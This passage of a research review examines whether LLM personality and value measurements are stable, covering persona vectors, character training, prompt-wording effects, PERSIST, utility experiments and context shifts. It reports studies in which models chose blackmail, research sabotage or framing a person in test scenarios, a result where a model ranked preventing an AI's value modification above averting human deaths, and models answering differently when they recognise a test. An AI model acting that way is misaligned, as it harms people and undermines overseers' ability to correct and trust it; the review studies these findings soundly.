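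This is good evidence that the model contains features that causally influence trait-related choices, but it does not show that the model has a stable level of any trait. Similarly, caffeine makes people more alert, but this does not prove that some people are permanently more alert than others. Zhang and colleagues set a feature to a high or low level and observed the effect. To establish consistency, they would have to record how active the feature is in many contexts without intervening, and check whether that level differs reliably between models. Persona vectors also provide a mechanism for instability, since a system prompt can shift them.

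In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how internal traits vary with the subject of a conversation. They gave two models with 8 billion weights each opposite personality prompts and questions on 30 topics. For each topic, they identified the neurons (single units of the network) that activated more often under one prompt than the other, by more than ten percentage points. The neurons associated with one trait varied greatly by topic. On a map of the activation patterns, the largest distance between two topics for the same trait was comparable to the distance between different traits.

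That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of topic, because 30 topics form 435 pairs and the most distant pair will be unusual. Wei and colleagues also found that questions on the same topic produced similar patterns, which they liken to the if-then profiles that psychologists have described in people. However, the method they used to display these patterns picks out whatever best separates the labelled topics, and the patterns may partly reflect the subject matter itself. Still, the study makes it doubtful that a trait corresponds to one fixed set of neurons that works the same way in every situation.

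### How far character training carries over

For a default assistant to have a steady character, post-training must affect its behaviour far beyond the examples used. Anthropic has described character training that favours broad traits over narrow opinions, with first-person statements such as "I am interested in ethics". These statements closely resemble questionnaire items, so a model that has learned them may agree with a similar item whether or not it shows the trait in its other behaviour.

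Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this kind of carry-over for serious misconduct. Their tests place an AI in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the misconduct in 22 per cent of cases on average. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set lowered it to about 1 per cent.

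A different kind of training matched that last result with a twenty-eighth as much text. It used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, whereas in the tests the AI had to act for itself. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A good score can therefore reflect practice on similar material rather than a general disposition.

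The tests also showed that the trained character depends partly on the name the AI is given. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, although the rate was still high under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that another name detaches the model from its safety-trained character, and it falls back on what it learned in pre-training about AIs in stories.

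Earlier training also affects what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

Lindsey, of Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI has also warned that models which appear aligned in training and internal tests may not be robustly aligned in use.

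The two Anthropic findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' training on test-like situations generalised poorly, and their advice data show that better-chosen material can sometimes avoid this. Their evidence is more detailed because it comes from controlled comparisons, whereas Lindsey offers a general judgement in a post about research priorities. But Lindsey's judgement concerns character training as a whole, and Kutasov and colleagues studied only a few extreme acts, so we cannot tell from a blackmail rate near zero whether a model is equally outgoing when it writes a poem, drafts a contract and comforts a grieving user.

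## How scores change with wording, item order and answer format

If a trait drives the answers to a questionnaire, the answers should stay the same when the questions are changed in ways that don't affect their meaning. "Is talkative" and "Is often chatting" describe the same habit, so they should get the same answer. It also should not matter whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers, or whether "strongly agree" comes first or last. Changing the task around a question can shift scores further, but a new task, unlike a new label for the same option, may be a good reason to answer differently.

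*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) cites two studies in which reversing the answer options left people's personality scores unchanged. Early studies of this kind on language models reached opposite conclusions.

### The early dispute

*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed that a model's answers are valid only if they do not depend on the order of the options. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, had an average openness score of 3.30 with the options in their original order and 2.95 with the order reversed. The average changed only modestly, but the standard deviation of the answers fell from 1.63 to 0.47. The answers had been spread toward both ends of the scale and were now mostly near the middle, so many of them must have changed.

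Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, asked 17 models at temperature 0 to answer yes or no to whether they agreed with 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires. They made trivial changes to the prompt, such as adding a space or replacing "Answer" with "Response", and counted how many individual answers stayed the same. GPT-4 kept 88 to 95 per cent of its answers, depending on the change. Falcon-7B, a small model, stopped giving any valid answers when a space followed the final colon.

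They also swapped the order of "yes" and "no", replaced them with "true" and "false", and reversed the meaning of the statements in two ways. Of the 15 models in this part of the study, only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a consistency of 0.6 on all four measures. This was a low threshold, since random answers would score about 0.5.

To compare scores on whole scales, Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three of Meta's Llama 2 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with 60 items per trait. They used three prompt templates from earlier publications, each with the answer scale in its original and reversed order. ChatGPT's average openness was 4.48 with the first template, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third. Of the 30 comparisons for ChatGPT, 29 showed a statistically significant difference, as did between 19 and 26 for the Llama models.

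Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, came to the opposite conclusion, that GPT-3.5's answers were satisfactorily reliable. They combined five instruction templates, including the three that Gupta and colleagues had used, with five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders, which gave 2,500 settings. In each setting, GPT-3.5 completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory at temperature 0, with the items in random order. Its trait scores had standard deviations of about 0.4 across the settings, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 between people in a large human sample.

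### Single answers and averaged scores

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Shu and colleagues counted changes in individual answers, while Huang and colleagues studied scale scores, which average many answers and can stay fairly stable even when the individual answers change. Suppose that rewording ten items moves each answer by one point, up or down at random. All ten answers change, but their average typically moves by only 1/√10, or about 0.3 points.

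This does not explain Gupta and colleagues' result, because they also averaged the answers. If the answers to 60 items each changed at random by one point, the average would move by about 0.13, but ChatGPT's openness score moved by 1.9, so the answers must have shifted in the same direction. The five trait scores also shifted together. With the first template, all five averages were between 3.7 and 4.6, so ChatGPT appeared both very extraverted (4.57) and very neurotic (4.27). With the third, all five were between 2.4 and 2.7.

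The templates thus seem to have changed which part of the scale ChatGPT used more than how it described itself. This is a response bias, which *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) treats as the main source of such profiles. In the third template, 1 meant "agree" and 5 meant "disagree". Reversing these meanings changed the openness score from 2.57 to 3.60, almost a mirror image around the midpoint of 3. This would happen if ChatGPT gave much the same digits whichever end meant "agree", but a failure to reverse the scores in the analysis would look the same.

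The results may differ because Huang and colleagues compared templates after averaging over labels, languages and both option orders, so biases towards one label or one end of the scale could partly cancel out. They also presented about half the questionnaire at a time, while Gupta and colleagues asked one item per prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that the results differ because Gupta and colleagues took the most likely answer rather than an average, but this is unconvincing because both groups ran their models at or near temperature 0.

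Even the average scores were less stable than the main result suggests. The appendix of the study by Huang and colleagues compares each wording of the items with the other four, and the differences imply that GPT-3.5's average extraversion score was about 0.44 points higher with one wording of the eight items than with another. For GPT-4-Turbo, the standard deviations across settings were 0.72 to 0.87, as large as the differences between people.

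Reliability also depends on how much respondents differ from each other, so comparing a model's spread with the spread among people reveals little about it. The four models in the study had similar averages, which for openness ranged only from 3.77 to 4.31. Treating the models as respondents and the settings as error, the reliability of a score from one random setting is about 0.03 for agreeableness, 0.11 for openness and 0.31 for neuroticism. Four models are too few for precise estimates, and models that all receive the same prompt may keep their order better than these figures suggest. But a published score from one prompt is of very little use for comparing a model with another that was tested with a different prompt.

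### PERSIST

The largest study of these effects is PERSIST, which appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026 under the title *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than 2 million responses. Their abstract mentions 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are not open. The study used six of the 29, including the Claude models, only in its test of reasoning.

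The models answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and the 27 items of the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers asked the items one by one in a single conversation, in 250 random orders. They also had a language model write 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked the paraphrases. They mainly measured how much the answers to each item varied across runs, using the standard deviation.

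Larger models varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. If nine items varied this much independently, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.1. Answers within one conversation are probably not independent, so the real standard deviation of the average could be higher.

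Some of the apparent gain in stability with model size may not be real. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, often beyond the usual human range. An answer already at 5 cannot go higher, and Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling could reduce variation without making the underlying behaviour steadier.

Paraphrasing the items produced more variation than reordering them in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the small models less consistent and the four large ones more consistent. The large models may have used their earlier answers as a guide. If so, they would look more consistent on a long questionnaire given in one conversation than on questions asked separately.

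Answers varied more when models wrote out their reasoning. These models assigned a higher probability to the digit they finally chose, but their reasoning led them to different digits in different runs. This comparison used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work poorly at 0. At 0.6, the software samples both the reasoning and the answer, so some of the extra variation is probably sampling noise rather than sensitivity to item order.

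Many of the items behind these results make little sense for a chatbot, so the researchers rewrote them. "Is depressed, blue", for instance, became "Focuses on negative aspects". The models' answers to the rewritten items were no steadier, so the oddness of the human questions cannot fully explain the instability. But nobody has validated the new items, and poor replacements could be just as unstable as the originals for different reasons.

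Several results changed between the first preprint, which Tosato and colleagues released in 2025, and the published version.

| Result | Preprint, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per item, models above 400 billion weights | Above 0.4 | Above 0.3 |
| Shift from reordering the items | 20 per cent of the scale on average | Large, but no overall figure |
| Items rewritten for models | More variable than the originals | No significant difference |
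| Reasoning, original questionnaires | No significant overall change | More variable |
| Paraphrasing, models below 50 billion weights | Less variable than reordering alone | No significant difference |

The published version covers more reasoning models than the preprint, and its rewritten items are closer in style to the originals. In the preprint, for example, "Is talkative" became "I generate lengthy, detailed responses". The changes in the table suggest that the main finding, that every model shows some variation, is more secure than the finer comparisons between conditions.

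### Why temperature 0 does not help

Apart from the reasoning test, PERSIST ran at temperature 0, which guarantees the same answer only if the text is also the same. One can split the variance of a score X across prompts and runs into two parts:

Var(X) = average of Var(X | prompt) + variance of E(X | prompt)

A model's test score varies randomly between runs of the same prompt, and its expected score varies from prompt to prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the variation between runs.

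When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, changing the item order changes the prompt for almost every item. The prompt includes the earlier items and the model's answers to them, so "Is talkative" might follow "Is reserved" in one order and "Is full of energy" in another. As with the party item earlier, a slight change in the probabilities can move the answer by a whole point. Tosato and colleagues note that reordering makes no difference when each item has its own conversation, because the model sees the same text every time.

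Huang and colleagues found much smaller effects of item order. In a separate test with 100 of their settings, GPT-3.5's average extraversion was 4.11 with the items in their original order and 3.94 with random orders, and the other traits changed by similar amounts or less. The two studies are compatible because Huang and colleagues again looked at averages, while PERSIST looked at single items.

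### Does instability show a flaw in the architecture?

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models lack, or may lack, the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. They conclude this because the instability persisted across model families and sizes, and because reasoning, conversation history and better-suited items did not reliably remove it. They think the likely cause is a superposition of perspectives, which Kovač and colleagues trace to diverse training text, and that this may prevent a stable core from forming.

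The experiments do not support a conclusion about architecture, because the open models all use variants of one basic design, the transformer. These models still differ considerably in how much their answers vary, and the proposed cause, diverse training text, is a feature of the training data rather than the architecture. Developers could probably train a transformer to answer "neutral" to every personality item, whatever the order and wording. This would show that the architecture allows perfectly stable scores, but also that stable scores can reveal nothing about how a model behaves.

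PERSIST measured only what models say about themselves, not how they behave, which Tosato and colleagues list as a limitation. They nevertheless warn that rare answers, two or three standard deviations from the mean, could appear in use as sudden and dangerous shifts. With a standard deviation of 0.3, three standard deviations are less than one step on the scale, such as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". It is unclear how a difference of that size would affect medical or legal advice.

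Finally, the study had no human participants. People's answers also vary when they retake a questionnaire, and without a group that took the same 71 items repeatedly, in different orders and wordings, we cannot tell how much of the variation is peculiar to models. PERSIST strongly supports the claim that a model's answer to one item under one prompt is a poor measurement, but that claim is weaker than the one about architecture.

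### Newer models

Studies from 2026 still find large effects of prompt form in small models. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models with up to 14 billion weights, including versions of Google's Gemma 4. They gave each model five personas and, for every item and persona, 625 prompts that should be equivalent, made by combining five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the option labels. They read the probabilities of the five options directly instead of sampling answers, then measured how far probability had to move along the scale to turn one prompt's distribution into another's. For example, moving half of the probability from 3 to 4 counts as 0.5.

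On the Big Five Inventory, responses to two equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 points, depending on the model. In most models, the instruction and the option labels mattered more than the wording of the item. Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, these supposedly irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation on some items than the choice of persona did. The comparison with personas may be somewhat unfair to the models, because the personas mostly described hobbies and habits and often gave little hint of how the person would answer. This does not affect the measured differences between equivalent prompts.

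Schwager and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, who argued that rigid scoring exaggerates how sensitive models are to prompts. Some models, for instance, put much of their probability on words outside the answer scale. But Alibaba's two largest Qwen3 models put less than 2.2 per cent there and were still sensitive to prompts, so this particular problem cannot explain their sensitivity.

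Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared questions about opinions and values with factual multiple-choice questions. They tested four families of open models at temperature 0. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer. For opinion questions this share was 0.89 when they paraphrased the instruction, 0.74 when they changed the layout and 0.33 when they reordered the options. For factual questions it was 0.94, 0.87 and 0.49.

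The pattern for paraphrases and layout is plausible, since a factual question has a right answer, which should keep the model's choice stable. The figures for option order look too low. A model that knows the answer to a science question should still choose it when it moves from B to D, and current open models know most such answers. If the analysis compared the letters instead of the options they labelled, even a perfectly consistent model would have scored badly.

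Scores also change with the language of a questionnaire and how researchers divide it up. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that play survey respondents, found that average answers to an item differed by 0.05 points between two identical runs and by 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English versions of the questionnaire. Splitting the questionnaire into 12 separate requests also changed the results. The largest change was 1.26 standard deviations, in a subscale score for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

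Changes in wording can change a study's conclusions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models' answers to the Political Compass, an online test of political views, in different languages. GPT-3.5's position on the economic axis differed between languages by 2.125 points with the official wording and by −0.031 points with a paraphrased version. Four of the five models shifted consistently between Spanish and English with the paraphrased version, but only one did with the official wording.

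It is unclear whether models have become less sensitive over the years to how test items are presented. Larger models varied less in PERSIST, as did the larger Llama and Qwen3 models in Schwager and colleagues' study. But in the same study, the larger Gemma and Ministral models were more sensitive than the smallest ones in their families. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on a full set of changes to wording, order and labels, so it is unknown how sensitive those models still are.

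## How scores change with the task, the conversation and the assigned persona

People behave differently in different situations, and there is also some reason for a model's answers to differ between a conversation in which it writes a news article and one in which it comforts a user. Large changes are a problem for measurement, but less of one if they are predictable.

### Utilities from forced choices

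The best-known evidence for stability comes from choices between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking option A would look like indifference. They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, by fitting this formula to the choices:

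P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility from one choice to the next, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the difference into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.5 and 1.0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better one 69 per cent of the time.

A single set of utilities may not fit a model's choices. For example, a model might choose a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot and a parrot over a kayak. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. The fit also improved with model size. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems had emerged in language models.

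They tested the robustness of these utilities in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options, and placed the question after long software engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions and were much more stable than scores on most questionnaires are when researchers reword them.

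The correlation calls for caution because the outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, so it will be high as long as the model ranks disasters at the bottom and benefits at the top. The logs also made the context longer without giving the model a reason to choose differently, since the choice had nothing to do with the software task.

### Five contexts and 1.2 million choices

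In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog (vlog) script, and that they had to choose between two options to complete it. The researchers set the task in a line before the question and, in a line after the options, told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it answered A or B. In a fifth, neutral context, it received only the bare question. They tested five models, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

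About half of these choices compared 15 countries on six qualities. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published indicators. Each model compared all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in each order, for every quality and context.

For each model, quality and pair of contexts, the researchers then tested whether the model's choices differed between the contexts by more than chance would explain. The difference was statistically significant in 111 of the 300 tests (37 per cent). The researchers also tried paraphrases and different temperatures on one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

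| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37 per cent |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10 per cent |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5 per cent |

These figures are the percentage of tests that came out significant, so they do not mean that the model reversed 37 per cent of its decisions. Each test used up to 8,400 choices, enough to detect quite small shifts. About 5 per cent of such tests will come out significant even when nothing has changed, so the result for temperature is what chance alone would produce. Three significant tests out of 30 is not clearly more than chance either. Deployment context produced significant results far more often than chance would.

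Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of significant tests, 33 of 60, and the smallest Llama model had the fewest, 15. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context grows with capability. This may be true, but a shift of the same size is also easier to detect in a model that chooses more consistently within each context. Five models are too few to separate the two explanations.

Some of the shifts are hard to defend as sensible adaptation. A country's life expectancy does not depend on whether it is mentioned in a vlog or elsewhere, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made significantly different choices about life expectancy in six of the ten pairs of contexts, and about democracy in eight. These shifts were probably small. The gap between the average ranks of richer countries (the Global North) and poorer ones (the Global South) moved by only 0.4 places between contexts on these two factual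 qualities, compared with 1.9 on the matters of taste.

Compared with its own average across contexts, every model ranked the Global South higher when writing a vlog and the Global North higher when given the bare question. Kerche and colleagues had earlier audited GPT-4o-mini using bare questions and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North. That may hold for bare questions, but an audit based on vlog scripts would probably have found a weaker bias.

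### Why the order can hold while exchange rates move

The other choices came from a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. Its 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and the model's own shutdown. The overall order of the outcomes hardly depended on the context. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order.

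A correlation this high still leaves room for many changes. The formula for rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a Σd² of about 833, or 16.7 per outcome, so a typical move is about four places. The average move in the data was 2.5 places, with a few outcomes moving much further. For the average model, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts.

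Most of these changes in ranking were among similar outcomes. Nuclear war stayed near the bottom in every context, while the order of the outcomes about human life changed considerably. Trhlik and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an objective standard for such comparisons. It could also be because the outcomes have similar utilities. If a model is almost indifferent between averting a death in one region and in another, a tiny shift in utility will swap their order, but no plausible shift will rank nuclear war above a gift of money.

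The exchange rates between outcomes were less stable across contexts than the order of the outcomes. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios, one per context, was 2.47 times the smallest. Suppose receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1.0 and averting a death has 2.0 in one context, and they have 0.5 and 2.5 in another. The order is the same in both, so the rank correlation is perfect, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5.

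Mazeika and colleagues' claim of stability is compatible with Trhlik and colleagues' evidence against it. A new task changes the purpose of a choice, while unrelated software logs and new option labels do not. A correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes can also stay high even when neighbouring outcomes swap ranks and the distances between outcomes change.

The 2.47-fold figure compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, so random error alone would push it above 1, and the tests of paraphrase and temperature covered only the country rankings. Ratios also become very large when the outcome in the denominator is close to "no change". The average over pairs of contexts is a better guide to what happens when one context replaces another, and it shows a 1.55-fold difference for the median pair of outcomes.

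Trhlik and colleagues write that the monetary value of a life can nearly double between contexts, because the ratio between the utilities of a life and a large sum of money moved by a factor of about 1.9. This follows only if utility rises in proportion to money. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, often fits the utility of a quantity N very well. On such a curve, the quantity needed to match a given utility U is exp((U − b)/a), so a rise in utility of only about 0.7a doubles the quantity. Their most widely reported result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, is an exchange rate of this kind. Such rates are probably even more sensitive to context than the 2.47-fold figure suggests.

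In the smaller experiment, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing an AI from having its values modified ranked above averting a single death in six of the seven world regions. This held for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety evaluation that used only the bare question would not have detected this ranking.

### The bare prompt as a context

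In the country rankings, every model leaned further towards the Global North when asked the bare question than it did on average across the contexts. In the utility experiment, only the Reddit post differed more from the remaining contexts than the bare question did. These results are some evidence against treating the answer to the bare question as the model's real preference and the other answers as distortions of it. If they were distortions, one might expect each task to shift the answers in a different direction, which would leave the bare question's results somewhere in the middle.

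The bare question differs somewhat from the other four contexts, as expected, since those are all writing tasks. But without a task, the models also used a formal style in their reasoning, similar to that of the school essays, and hedged more than in any other context. A question about which state of the world one would prefer, with only two lettered options, resembles an exam or a survey, and the models seem to have treated it like one.

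A bare prompt gives researchers a fixed reference point for comparing models. But there is no particular reason to think it represents how a model behaves in use, where people seldom ask it to choose between lettered outcomes. Trhlik and colleagues also note that they cannot tell from their experiment whether a task changes the model's preferences or its prediction of what the user wants. For example, a model may pick the more provocative option for a Reddit post only because that option makes a better post.

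### Conversation topics and assigned personas

That ambiguity does not arise when the context is unrelated to the question. Asking a model for a joke should not change its answers to a values questionnaire that follows, but telling it to answer as Gandalf, the wizard from Tolkien's novels, should. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, built their study on this distinction between unwanted and wanted change. A model that plays personas well should give different scores for different characters and the same scores for one character after different conversations.

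The researchers tested 21 models from that period, none of them close to the best available today. Each model first had a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a copy of itself that played a human user. The researchers then asked it the 40 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten values such as benevolence, tradition and power. They asked each item separately, following the same conversation each time.

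They measured stability in two ways. Rank-order stability here compares the same characters in two contexts instead of the same people at two dates. It is high if the characters who score below Gandalf on benevolence after a chat about chess also score below him after a poem. Within-profile stability compares one respondent's ten values with each other, and it is high if Gandalf ranks benevolence above power in every context.

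The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 when simulating 60 of Tolkien's characters and 0.50 when simulating 50 real people. Kovač and colleagues cite studies in which people's values had a rank-order stability of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The simulated personas' ranking therefore changed more when the topic changed than people's ranking did over those two or eight years.

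Within-profile stability looked much better. Without a persona prompt, Mixtral reached 0.84, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the two groups of people. But the comparison favors the model, because its stability was measured over a few messages and theirs over several years. The measure also tends to give high scores to any respondent with a conventional profile, because benevolence tends to score higher than power whoever is answering.

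As simulated conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability across Tolkien's characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while its within-profile stability hardly changed. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters were drifting towards the same profile. Each character kept a steady order of values, but that order became increasingly similar across characters. When the characters barely differ, small random changes are enough to change their ranking.

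They suspect that instruction training causes this drift by pulling every character back towards a helpful assistant. If so, the same training could make the default assistant steadier and personas less durable. Their results fit this. With no persona assigned, instruction-trained models nearly always had more stable profiles than their base versions, but they were not consistently more stable across personas. A persona score taken at the start of a long conversation is therefore weak evidence of what the score would be at the end.

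### Imagined places and life events

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied changes that personality psychologists have also measured in people. They gave models the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, before and after assigning them one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Each trait has 12 items scored from 1 to 5, so each trait's total ranges from 12 to 60.

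After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its agreeableness by 5.6, while its neuroticism rose by 11.6. The drop in extraversion is equivalent to a shift of a little less than one step on the answer scale for every extraversion item. Places had smaller effects on the same model, typically lowering conscientiousness by about 2 points and raising neuroticism by up to 5.

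The study also reports some changes on other scales, where the numbers are much smaller. For life events, it gives changes in standard deviations, so GPT-4o-mini's fall of 10.3 points in extraversion appears as −1.68. The average change across the five traits after divorce, ignoring direction, is 1.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 in the research on people that the study uses as its standard. Yu and colleagues conclude that models overreact, often by more than a factor of ten.

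This overstates the evidence, because the standard deviations probably measure different things. The one for people reflects how much individuals differ from one another, while the one for a single model can only reflect how much its scores vary between runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion reportedly fell by 18.5 standard deviations after a divorce. Since no total can fall by more than 48 points, that standard deviation must have been below 2.6 points, which is small enough to make even modest changes look large.

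Some of the other figures are unusable. For each trait, the standardised changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, an open OpenAI model, are the human values multiplied by a constant, which must be an error. For places, the study's regression coefficients average between 0.02 and 0.08 for models and between 0.3 and 0.8 for people. GPT-4o-mini's coefficients are far smaller than their standard errors, and Gemini's have the opposite sign from its changes in points. The changes in points are safer evidence, and they show that an imagined setback can move a model's scores by a large part of the scale.

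Yu and colleagues told the models to immerse themselves fully in the situation, said that it might influence their answers, and reminded them of their earlier scores. A model that then answers like someone going through a divorce is partly following instructions, so a real user who mentions a divorce in passing might have less effect.

An explicit persona prompt moved the scores further and made them steadier. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 on extraversion when the prompt described a highly extraverted person and 20.9 when it described a very introverted one, a difference of almost 32 points. When the prompt specified a personality in this way, an imagined divorce changed the model's extraversion score by at most 3.3 points, compared with 10.3 without the description. The model apparently relied more on the description because it was more specific than the event.

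The software around a model can affect its scores as much as the situation does. Yu and colleagues also tested AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building AI agents, running on GPT-4o-mini. In most of the locations, its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points, about ten times as much as when GPT-4o-mini answered on its own. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the system prompt and other text the framework adds. A model's score in a plain chat therefore doesn't reliably predict the score of an agent built on it.

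### Recognising a personality test

A questionnaire is part of the context, and a model given enough of its questions can identify it. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale.

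| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved towards the end of the scale that people consider desirable, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Salecha and colleagues found this bias in all eight models they compared, but it was much weaker in some. When the batch size rose from 1 to 10, scores changed by an average of 0.18 standard deviations in Llama 2 and 0.98 in Llama 3.

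The researchers attribute the shift to the models recognising the test. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. In a more direct test, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and then asked only one question. This moved the scores about as much as showing five questions at once. The prompt contained no other items, so the model could not have been matching its answers to each other.

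When all the items were reversed, GPT-4's scores still moved in the desirable direction in larger batches, though by less than half as much. A tendency to agree more in larger batches can't explain the shift by itself either, because it would have moved the scores on reversed items in the opposite direction. But part of the effect does depend on whether the items are reversed. Rewording the items, randomizing their order and changing the temperature made little difference.

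The scores from single items are not necessarily the true ones. Four of the five are within about a third of a point of the middle of the scale, where a model would also score if it had no basis for answering. A model that gives neutral answers to isolated statements, but answers that make it look good on a recognisable test, may have no underlying score for either method to measure.

People usually know when they are taking a personality test, so this varies little among them. Whether a model detects a test depends on the format the researcher chooses. Some of the studies that disagree about model personality asked one item at a time, while others presented half a questionnaire at once. *The Personality Trap* (2026) concludes from this line of research that questionnaires may partly measure models' tendency to give desirable answers instead of stable traits.

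### Answering as a therapy client

Newer models' scores do not always become more desirable when the models recognise a test. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and gave them clinical questionnaires. One was the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored out of 21. For people, a score of 10 to 14 indicates moderate anxiety, and 15 or more indicates severe anxiety.

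Scores were very different when the models got the whole questionnaire in one prompt instead of one question at a time. ChatGPT's score in its extended reasoning mode dropped from 12 to 0, as Salecha and colleagues' account would predict. But Gemini 3.0 Pro's score rose from 15 to 19, and the faster Gemini model's score rose from 7 to 16.

Khadangi and colleagues added an experiment in July 2026 in which they kept the questions the same and changed how the interviewer behaved before and during the test. They ran 25 sessions with each interviewer style.

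| Interviewer's style | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80 per cent |
| Cognitive therapy, reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96 per cent |
| Neutral, structured interview | 0.04 | None |
| Distant, declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | None |

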